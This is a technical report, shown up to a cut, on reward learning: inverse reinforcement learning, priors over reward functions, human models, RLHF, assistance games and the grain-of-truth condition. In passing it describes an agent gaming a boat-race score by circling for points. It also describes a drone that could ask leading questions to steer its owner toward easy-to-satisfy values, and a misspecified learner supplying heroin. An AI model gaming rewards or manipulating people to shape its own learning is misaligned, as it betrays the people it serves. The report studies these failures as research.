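# Priors and Human Models in Reward Learning: Misspecification and the Grain-of-Truth Condition

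## Learning a reward function from human behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard set-up, a designer hand-writes the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. In reward learning, the machine instead infers a reward function that would explain what people do, choose, correct or rate. The designer must still supply a prior, which specifies how plausible each candidate reward function is before any data arrive, and a human model, which describes how people act on what they want.

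### Why hand-written reward functions fail

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to the reward, because the points for hitting targets made going in circles the optimal behaviour.

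A better rule for a boat race is easy to think of, but a reward function for driving is harder to write down because drivers trade off many considerations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this difficulty as their reason for learning from an expert's demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made a similar point about a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, since nobody knows how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. People can still drive and recognise a properly scrambled egg, and reward learning tries to use these abilities.

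### The inverse problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step in a changing world. It has these parts:

- A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car, in an example from Steinhardt and Evans, the states are its possible locations and orientations.
- An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as sending a signal to the steering. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
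- A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.
- The reward function $R$ gives a number for each step.
- The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. The value of action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

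Planning goes from a reward function to a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way, from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process to the reward function that the behaviour optimises. Ng and Russell (2000) studied this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The argument for learning a reward function rather than copying the expert's policy directly is that when the environment changes, the machine can compute a new policy from the same reward function, whereas a copied policy may no longer fit.

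Ng and Russell first characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among the reward functions, they used a heuristic that favours those that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole set of candidates and put a probability on each. An expert's actions then count as evidence, and Bayes' rule says how to weigh it:

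$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\cdot P(R)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward function given the observed behaviour. The sign $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant", where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. On the right, $P(R)$ is the prior, and the other factor is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function $R$ would behave as this person did. The human model supplies the likelihood. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) groups the prior and the human model with the list of possible goals and calls the result a "population model". The name fits because the three together are a claim about what people might want and how they go about getting it.

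Neither the prior nor the human model can be learned from data in the ordinary way. An engineer can check a model of a car's dynamics by driving the car, but nobody observes a person's reward function directly, as Steinhardt and Evans stress. There are therefore no recorded pairs of reward and behaviour from which to learn how the two are related.

Besides the formula in their human model, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and isn't exploring at random, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets them treat the observed actions as independent given $R$, so the likelihood of a long record is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. A small error in the likelihood of one step is therefore multiplied in again at every similar step.

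Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine acting on the expert's behalf minimises expected loss by following the optimal policy for the mean reward function under the posterior. They also showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero, even though the algorithm has no explicit prior.

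### Three standard human models

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three human models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy (Skalse and Abate, 2023, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Under **optimality** the person only ever takes a best action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad\text{only if}\quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

If we assume that the person always acts optimally, each observed action rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better. A single mistake by the person therefore rules out the true reward function too.

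**Boltzmann rationality** allows for slips. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the choice becomes optimal. When $\beta = 1$, a person choosing between two actions takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. Ramachandran and Amir used this likelihood (their symbol for $\beta$ is $\alpha$), and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, still describes it as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

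Under **maximum causal entropy** the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour varied:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The model grew out of work by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used the principle of maximum entropy to get a well-defined probability distribution over behaviour. Its solution looks almost the same as the Boltzmann formula, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, except that a "soft" value replaces $Q^*$:

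$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

The Boltzmann and causal entropy models agree on a single choice but differ when a choice leads to further choices. Suppose that one door leads to a room with one exit worth 1, and another leads to a room with two exits worth 1 each, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting. $Q^*$ is 1 for both doors, so the Boltzmann model predicts an even split. The soft value of the second door is $1 + \log 2$, about 1.69, so the causal entropy model predicts that two in three people will take it. If people split evenly, a learner with the Boltzmann model infers that the exits are equally good. A learner with the causal entropy model infers from the same behaviour that the single exit is worth about 0.69 more than either of the others.

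The use of exponentials is partly justified by a short argument from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which Pitis restates. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. This is a form of the condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. So the function that turns value differences into ratios must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials, $\exp(\beta d)$ for a difference $d$.

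The condition can lead to implausible predictions when options are similar. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee equally and picks tea half the time. If the same coffee is also offered in a cup of another colour, as a third option, the formula predicts that they will pick tea only a third of the time. Pitis grants that the condition fails for similar or correlated options and offers it as a standard for designing agents, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that random noise around the best choice does not cover all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. For example, people may still be finding out what they like, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. Skalse and Abate treat all three standard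 models as misspecified for human behaviour, meaning that none of them describes the true process behind it.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Much of the data in reward learning consists of answers to the question "which of these two is better?" Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to bring these answers under the same formula as demonstrations. They treat every piece of feedback as a Boltzmann-rational choice from some set of options $C$:

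$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

For a demonstration, $C$ is everything the person could have demonstrated. When someone switches a robot off, $C$ has two members, pressing the button and leaving it alone. The designer has to specify $C$, so it is another part of the human model. Jeon and colleagues warn that a guess about options the machine never sees can be wrong.

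In a comparison the person sees both options, $A$ and $B$. The sum then has two terms, and dividing top and bottom by $\exp(\beta\, r(A))$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from pairwise preferences. The probability of preferring one option to the other depends only on the difference in their rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Luce's argument is weaker here because it needs at least three options, and with two, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy his condition.

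### One update, worked through

A robot must carry a cup across a room with a rug in the middle. It can cross the rug or go around it, and its designer considers two possible reward functions. Under $R_1$, the owner cares about the rug, so going around is worth 2 and crossing is worth 0. Under $R_2$, the owner cares only about speed, so crossing is worth 1 and going around is worth 0. The prior probability is 0.3 for $R_1$ and 0.7 for $R_2$. The robot shows the owner both routes, and she picks the one around the rug.

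With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood of that choice is $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$ under $R_1$ and $1/(1+e) = 0.27$ under $R_2$. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.264 and 0.188. Dividing 0.264 by their sum gives $R_1$ a posterior of 0.58, so this one choice raises the probability the robot assigns to the rug mattering from 0.3 to 0.58.

How much the probability of $R_1$ changes depends on both of the designer's inputs. The table gives the posterior probability after the same answer for other settings of those inputs.

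| Assumed reliability of the owner | Prior on $R_1$: 30% | Prior on $R_1$: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ (random) | 30% | 1% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 58% | 3% |
| $\beta = 3$ | 90% | 18% |
| $\beta \to \infty$ (optimal) | 100% | 100% |

The owner did the same thing in every cell. More answers from her can overcome a low prior on a hypothesis, but a hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever she picks.

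### The same assumptions in RLHF and assistance games

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reward learning from comparisons on a large scale. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, an agent acts in a simulated robotics task or an Atari game, and a person watches pairs of clips one to two seconds long and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the person's answers as well as possible, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to score well on the network's current estimate. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The human model is Bradley–Terry with an assumed 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which the researchers added because people make some mistakes even when the difference is enormous.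 The researchers discarded pairs that the person called incomparable. The method has no explicit prior $P(R)$, but the choice of network limits which reward functions it can represent, and a penalty on large weights (regularisation) favours some of those over others, much as a prior would.

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share one decision problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the basic version, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know the reward function and must infer it while acting. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell used a morning routine to explain the difference from IRL. A robot that infers a person's reward function and naively adopts it as its own washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee, whereas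 a robot in an assistance game makes the coffee while the person is washing. The person may also act differently because the robot is learning from her, for instance by making her goal clearer. Christiano and colleagues regard their method as a special case of an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

In the simplest model of this kind in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the person's goal is a hidden part of the state of the world. The designer gives the robot a prior over that goal and an assumed rule linking goals to actions, which the robot uses to interpret what the person does. The dissertation also gives an example in which the rule is wrong. Someone who does not yet know which coffee she likes will try several, and a robot that assumes she already knows will mistake her experiments for preferences.

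## How a prior over reward functions is chosen, and how it goes wrong

A designer who leaves the reward function for a machine to learn must still decide which reward functions it can learn. Much of the work on IRL writes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots + \theta_n f_n(s)$$

A feature $f_i$ is a number that a program computes from the state, such as how many vases are broken. The designer picks the features and puts the prior on the weights $\theta$.

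Anything the designer did not make into a feature has zero weight under every hypothesis. Suppose the robot with the cup has features for the rug and for time, and a baby is asleep next door. However often the owner tiptoes past the nursery, the robot can explain her behaviour only in terms of the rug and time. It will continue to give the baby's sleep no weight, so it will wake the baby if that saves a second.

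Hand-written rewards also often omit things people care about. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain that people forget to mention many of their preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. A designer listing features for a prior can forget the same things, so choosing a prior is itself a specification task.

The designer cannot avoid choosing a prior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to picking the most probable reward function under some prior, whether or not their inventors stated one. Leaving the machine uncertain about ethics doesn't remove the task either. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a proposal to choose whatever does best in the worst case over a class of moral theories,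 and notes that someone still has to specify the class.

### Covering the truth is easier than stating it

The reply to this argument is that choosing a prior is easier than writing a reward function by hand, because the prior only has to include the right answer. If an owner might or might not care about each of twenty things, there are over a million combinations. Someone writing a reward function has to pick the right combination, but someone writing a prior only has to list the twenty things. If the list includes something the owner doesn't care about, the machine can learn that its weight is close to zero, though this takes some extra data.

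Armstrong (2015) writes in *Motivated Value Selection* that people proposed value learning because values are hard to code directly. The philosopher Daniel Dewey made one such proposal. He wrote in his abstract, which Tyler (2011) posted to an online discussion group, that the requirements for a value learner are "in some ways less demanding" than those for other kinds of agent.

The reply is correct, but the considerations that nobody thinks to write into a reward by hand are also the ones most likely to be missing from the list of twenty. Even with a complete list, a good deal depends on the prior, because if no behaviour bears on a weight, the posterior for that weight is just the prior. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it.

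### Wrong support, wrong weights, wrong features

A prior has **wrong support** when it assigns zero probability to the true reward function. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which designers keep a reward predictor small for efficiency. The predictor can represent so few reward functions that none is close to the true one, so it stays misaligned however much data it gets.

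A prior has **wrong weights** when it gives the truth some probability, but far too little. ("Weights" here means the probabilities of hypotheses, not the $\theta$s.) This can happen even when the designer tries to have no opinion. Suppose going around the rug takes the owner one minute, and crossing it does damage that she minds as much as losing $w$ minutes. The designer knows only that $w$ is between 0.01 and 100. A uniform prior on $w$ seems the obvious choice, though a designer who thinks in orders of magnitude would put the uniform prior on $\log w$, which makes the density of $w$ proportional to $1/w$. The table gives the probability, with $\beta = 1$, that $w$ is below 1, meaning that the owner would rather cross.

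| What the owner does | Uniform on $w$ | Uniform on $\log w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 50% |
| Goes around once | 0.4% | 26% |
| Crosses once | 47% | 89% |
| Crosses ten times out of ten | 99% | 99.9% |

Before any evidence, the average of $w$ is 50 under the uniform prior and 11 under the logarithmic one. A robot that acts on the mean reward, following Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, would therefore accept a detour of up to 50 minutes with the first prior and 11 with the second, even though both designers could describe their priors as neutral.

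Ten choices are enough for the two priors to lead to similar conclusions, and some experimental evidence suggests that data can make up for wrong weights. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards from Gaussian distributions. They gave their learner a uniform prior, which has the wrong shape, but it still recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. This was an easy test, though, because the learner had a separate reward for every state, so it had no features to misspecify.

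A prior has **wrong features** when the learner can fit the behaviour only by assigning reward to the wrong thing. Strictly speaking, this is a case of wrong support, but it is harder to notice because the fit may be excellent. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu, but an IRL system infers that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. A machine with that reward function would keep booking her vaccinations even if the vaccine stopped working.

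### Priors that designers write down

Ramachandran and Amir put their priors directly on the reward of each state rather than on the weights of features. When the designer knows nothing else, they treat the states as independent, and they match the shape of the prior to the problem:

- For a designer with no opinion, they suggest a uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Anything worse than $-R_{\max}$ is then impossible, so the designer has to know in advance how bad things can get.
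- Where most states hardly matter, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplacian, both of which peak at zero. The choice between them matters for rare, strong preferences. With equal standard deviations, a reward at least five standard deviations from zero is about 1,500 times more probable under the Laplacian.
- For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends. The formula they give is symmetric, however, and it puts a fifth of the states in the top tenth of the range, which is a lot of goals.

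Independence between states is also a strong assumption. If a machine makes it, learning that the owner dislikes footprints on one rug doesn't change what it expects about the next rug. Ramachandran and Amir noted that neighbouring states in adventure games tend to have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. They used an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that links each state to its neighbours. Shared features link states more tightly, since one weight covers every rug in the house. Shah and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on weights of this kind. With shared features, the machine needs far less data, but it depends on the designer having picked the right ones.

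A **simplicity prior** can be defined without choosing features. It gives each reward function a probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Every computable reward function gets nonzero probability, so the support is about as wide as it could be. Using this prior assumes that a short program can describe what people want.

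If the true reward function takes 100 more bits to describe than a cruder rival, its prior probability is lower by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A modest number of observations can make up this difference. Suppose the owner picks the option the true function favours 95 per cent of the time, as that function predicts, while the rival gives both options equal probability. Each choice then favours the true function by 0.71 bits on average, so the two functions become equally probable after about 140 choices. But only choices on which their predictions differ count as evidence. A rival that matches the true function in daily life and differs from it only in an emergency keeps its whole lead until an emergency occurs.

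De Font-Reaulx notes that AI safety researchers widely assume human values to be complex, and he lists burgers, free speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem as things with no obvious common denominator. He thinks the assumption is false, because people want most things for the sake of other things. In his proposal, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

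$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

If having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she believes the shot cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, then the shot is worth 1.5 to her. A machine that knew her attitude to pain and injury could work out her attitude to scorpions in the same way. The prior would then only need to cover basic values, but the machine would also need to know what she believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what the machine should do when those beliefs are false, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

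The widest prior in the literature is the one in Dewey (2011), *Learning what to value*. As LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes him, he proposed to give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule for assigning each a probability, given the agent's interactions so far. (A utility function here scores a whole history of observations and actions, where a reward function scores single steps.) *Value learners & wireheading* explains how the agent acts. It considers every history $h$ that might follow from an action, and weights each utility function by the probability it would have if that history came about:

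$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The same post describes a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 per cent probability to her wanting it at work, and a sandwich in the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to her workplace has an expected value of 0.6. Phoning her first has an expected value of 0.9, because the drone then knows where to go in each history that could follow, and the delay subtracts only 0.1. So the value learner has a reason to ask without being instructed to. But the designer still has to supply $P(U \mid h)$, which contains both the prior and the human model.

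### Priors taken from elsewhere

A designer can try to learn a prior from other tasks instead of writing one down. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations of many tasks to train a neural network. They looked for starting parameters that a few small adjustments, based on a handful of demonstrations, could turn into a good reward function for a new task. Keeping the parameters close to these starting values acts roughly like a Gaussian prior centred on them.

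Xu and colleagues trained a system on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, then gave it five demonstrations of each new task. When the task was to fetch an object and carry it to another place, in a house that had not appeared in training, the learned reward led to success 56 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a network trained from scratch. For plain navigation, the rates were almost the same (91 and 90 per cent). A network pre-trained in the ordinary way, by following the average gradient over the same earlier tasks, reached only 38 per cent on fetching, which was worse than training from scratch.

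The benefit also shrinks as data accumulate. In a simpler two-dimensional world, training from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, although it did work with some new objects. If nobody in the training houses had a reason to be quiet, the prior is unlikely to help much in the baby example. The method also assumes that all the earlier demonstrators followed the maximum entropy model, so an error in that human model would affect the prior as well.

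Shah and colleagues looked for evidence in the state of the house itself. If people have walked through a room for months and the vase in the middle is still intact, they were probably taking care not to break it. Their algorithm goes through all the pasts that could have led to the present state $s_0$, and asks how probable that state is under each set of weights:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

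The researchers added the inferred reward to an incomplete hand-written one, using it as a prior, and tested the result in small grid worlds. The robot walked around the vase without being told to. When it saw a basket holding two apples, it picked more. In another room, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, and the robot learned to put in the remaining battery before the train stopped. Two simpler methods, which penalise the robot for changing things, failed when the hand-written reward did not mention the train. However, not all the inferred weights were correct. A desire to keep the train running and a dislike of batteries would each leave the room in nearly the same state, so the algorithm inferred both.

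The method failed when a vase stood in a far corner. Alice, the simulated resident, would never have passed that way, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about vases, and the robot broke it. Shah and colleagues add that this happens only if the robot knows where Alice started. A uniform prior over her starting point allows for pasts in which she would have broken the vase, so its survival becomes evidence that she avoided it. The inferred reward therefore also depends on the prior over Alice's starting point.

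Jeon and colleagues include the same idea in their formula for choices by treating the present state as a choice people made from all possible states. That is reasonable for an untrodden carpet but less so for dust in the attic, which gathers without anyone choosing it. To tell the two apart, a machine needs a model of how a house changes when nobody acts, and Shah and colleagues concede that assuming known dynamics and hand-coded features is unrealistic. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-coded features with learned ones and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state, a much narrower task than working out what a household cares about.

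Everitt and colleagues report that Sarma and Hay suggested using the values rooted in brain circuitry that all mammals share as a prior, and learning the details from behaviour. Such a prior might cover preferences about scorpions, but it is harder to see how it would cover more abstract ones, such as those about Fermat's last theorem.

A language model could also supply a prior, because people have written so much about what they want. A designer could ask one to suggest features the designer may have forgotten, such as not waking the baby, or to rate how plausible each candidate reward function is. Both uses assume that what people write is a good guide to what they want. De Font-Reaulx's doubts about statistical prediction seem to apply here too. He accepts that Spotify can predict his taste in bands from other listeners' choices, but he expects such methods to do badly in highly personal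 or unprecedented situations. And if the developers trained the language model on human feedback, its ratings may reproduce any errors in the human model used in that training.

### The rule for updating the prior

Dewey's drone did well by asking where to go. Suppose that it takes every answer at face value and that her workplace is the easier trip. If a leading question ("At work, as usual?") raises the share of people who answer "work" from 60 to 90 per cent, the drone does better by asking the leading question. Armstrong called this problem motivated value selection. An agent that can influence what it learns has a reason to steer towards values that are easy to satisfy.

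Everitt and Hutter describe a remedy in which a single Bayesian agent both acts and learns. Such an agent cannot expect its actions to shift its beliefs, on average, in a direction it has planned. If the drone's model accounts for the question being leading, the drone will discount the answer. The answer "work" raises its probability of "work" from 60 to 67 per cent, the answer "home" lowers it to zero, and the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 60. This removes the reason to manipulate the owner, but it doesn't ensure that the drone learns the right thing. Everitt and Hutter call it an important open question which data and initial distribution would together guarantee correct learning.

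In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself. He thinks almost the whole problem lies in the bridging law, the assumption that links behaviour to preferences. The usual law is that a person knows her true reward function and acts on it with some noise. If a machine gives her heroin, she will ask for more, and under that law her request is evidence that she likes heroin. Assuming that her knowledge is noisy too doesn't help, because neither her ignorance nor her mistakes are random. Saying only that her knowledge is imperfect and her behaviour biased is true but too vague to calculate with. Armstrong therefore wants a joint prior over reward functions and policies, which would contain both the prior and the updating rule.

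Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a machine which solves an assistance game as a single reasoner would not deliberately rig its own learning. It might offer a person heroin as a test, see her ask for more, and take this as real evidence that she loves heroin. Armstrong replied that no machine would regard this as rigging, because according to its bridging law it is satisfying her preferences. The calculation with the leading question supports Shah's account of the machine's reasons, but on both accounts a machine with the wrong bridging law gives her the heroin.

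"Of little use" seems too strong. Two designers with the same human model ended up at 47 and 89 per cent after the owner crossed the rug once, and for scorpions there is no behaviour to interpret. But Armstrong is right that nobody can judge a prior over rewards without knowing what will update it. His *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* gives a small example. Someone tells a machine that she wants money, and confirms that she is sure when it asks. If the machine assumes that she already knows her reward function, it sets about maximising her money. If it assumes that she only partly knows what she wants, it goes on to ask how she would feel about having plenty of money that she couldn't spend, while everyone despised her. The two machines could have started with the same pool of reward functions, but the first has no hypothesis in which she is sure of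 her answer and has not yet thought it through.

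## What the grain-of-truth condition requires

The machine that stops asking about money has no hypothesis that fits the person it is talking to, so its prior fails what game theorists call the grain-of-truth condition. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who play the same game against each other endlessly, such as two shops that set their prices every morning. Each player knows his own payoffs but not the other's strategy. He starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the strategies the other might be following, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays whatever is best given that belief. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they have actually chosen, they learn to predict each other. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only his own strategy.

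A belief is compatible in this sense if it contains a **grain of truth**, meaning that it gives the other player's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. In reward learning, the machine has to predict a person, and its belief consists of the prior and the human model.

### Why a small weight costs only time

Write $x_{1:n}$ for a record of the owner's first $n$ choices. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives such a record a probability $\nu(x_{1:n})$, and the prior gives each hypothesis a weight $w(\nu)$. The learner's own prediction is the weighted mixture

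$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$$

Let $\mu$ be the process that really produces the choices. The mixture contains a grain of truth if $w(\mu) > 0$. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping every term except the one for $\mu$ can only make it smaller:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu(x_{1:n})$$

A learner that gave the truth a weight of 1 per cent will therefore never assign any record less than 1 per cent of its true probability. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

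$$\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The average of the left side, over the records that $\mu$ produces, is the KL divergence from $\mu$ to $\xi$, a measure of how badly $\xi$ predicts data drawn from $\mu$. It splits into one prediction error per step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

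The right side does not depend on $n$. The learner's total expected error is therefore bounded over all time, so its expected error per step must shrink towards zero.

The budget depends on the logarithm of the weight, so even a tiny weight leads to a moderate budget. Suppose the owner goes around the rug 95 per cent of the time but the learner still predicts 50 per cent. Each such prediction subtracts about 0.49 from the budget. The table shows how many predictions this bad or worse the learner can make, on average, before the budget runs out.

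| Prior weight of the truth | Error budget | Bad predictions at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 1 in $2^{20}$ (about a million) | 13.9 | 28 |
| 1 in $2^{100}$ | 69.3 | 140 |

The middle row uses the earlier list of twenty things the owner might care about, with equal prior weight on every combination. A weight of zero makes the bound infinite, so the argument gives no guarantee.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only a weaker condition, **absolute continuity**. The belief must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, including events about the whole infinite future. A grain of truth guarantees this, because it makes the believed probability of every event at least a fixed positive fraction of the true one. Absolute continuity does not guarantee a grain of truth. Suppose the owner will replace her rug in week $N$ with probability $2^{-N}$,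 while the machine gives that week a probability of $3 \cdot 4^{-N}$. Absolute continuity holds, because the machine gives every possible week a positive probability. But the ratio of its probability to the true one is $3 \cdot 2^{-N}$, which falls towards zero for later weeks, so its belief contains no grain of truth.

Authors use the term "grain of truth" differently. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls a positive weight on the true process a "strong" grain of truth and uses "grain of truth" for a property based on absolute continuity. This report uses "grain of truth" to mean a positive weight on the true process.

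### Hypotheses on a continuous scale

Many unknowns in reward learning are continuous, such as the reliability parameter $\beta$ or the number of minutes the rug is worth. A prior density spreads probability over a range, so each individual value has probability zero. This includes the true value, even if the designer chose the range well.

Absolute continuity can fail too. Suppose the owner goes around the rug with a fixed probability of 0.95, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over that probability. The long-run share of detours will be exactly 95 per cent, but the learner gives this event a probability of zero. The learner's predictions still become accurate. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that absolute continuity is a mild requirement in a finite game but a demanding one in an infinite game, where it also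 covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

The usual replacement asks for prior mass near the truth instead of on it. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, let $N_\varepsilon$ be the set of hypotheses whose expected error per step, measured by KL divergence from $\mu$, is below $\varepsilon$. Every such neighbourhood must have positive prior probability, $w(N_\varepsilon) > 0$. If we keep only the part of the mixture that lies in $N_\varepsilon$, the earlier argument gives

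$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}_n(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{w(N_\varepsilon)}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_n$ is the total error over $n$ steps. The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, so the average error goes to zero. The total is no longer bounded, though it grows slowly. With the uniform prior and the 95 per cent owner, it is about 3.6 after a thousand choices and 7.0 after a million.

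The condition is strict. If a hypothesis gives zero probability to something the person occasionally does, its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. A prior that allows only perfectly optimal people therefore puts no mass near anyone who ever makes a mistake. A prior that confines $\beta$ to values between 2 and 5 puts none near an owner whose $\beta$ is 1.

A prior can also look wide without meeting the condition. Nachbar (2003) notes in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that two beliefs with different descriptions can make identical predictions. For example, spreading probability evenly over every fixed sequence of heads and tails gives the same predictions as being certain that the coin is fair. A robot with that belief about its owner has every possible sequence of her choices among its hypotheses. Yet after watching her go around the rug a thousand times in a row, it would still give the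 next detour a probability of 50 per cent.

### The reward function and the human model together

To have a place in the mixture $\xi$, a hypothesis must assign probabilities to behaviour. A reward function does so only together with a human model $h$, so each hypothesis is really a pair:

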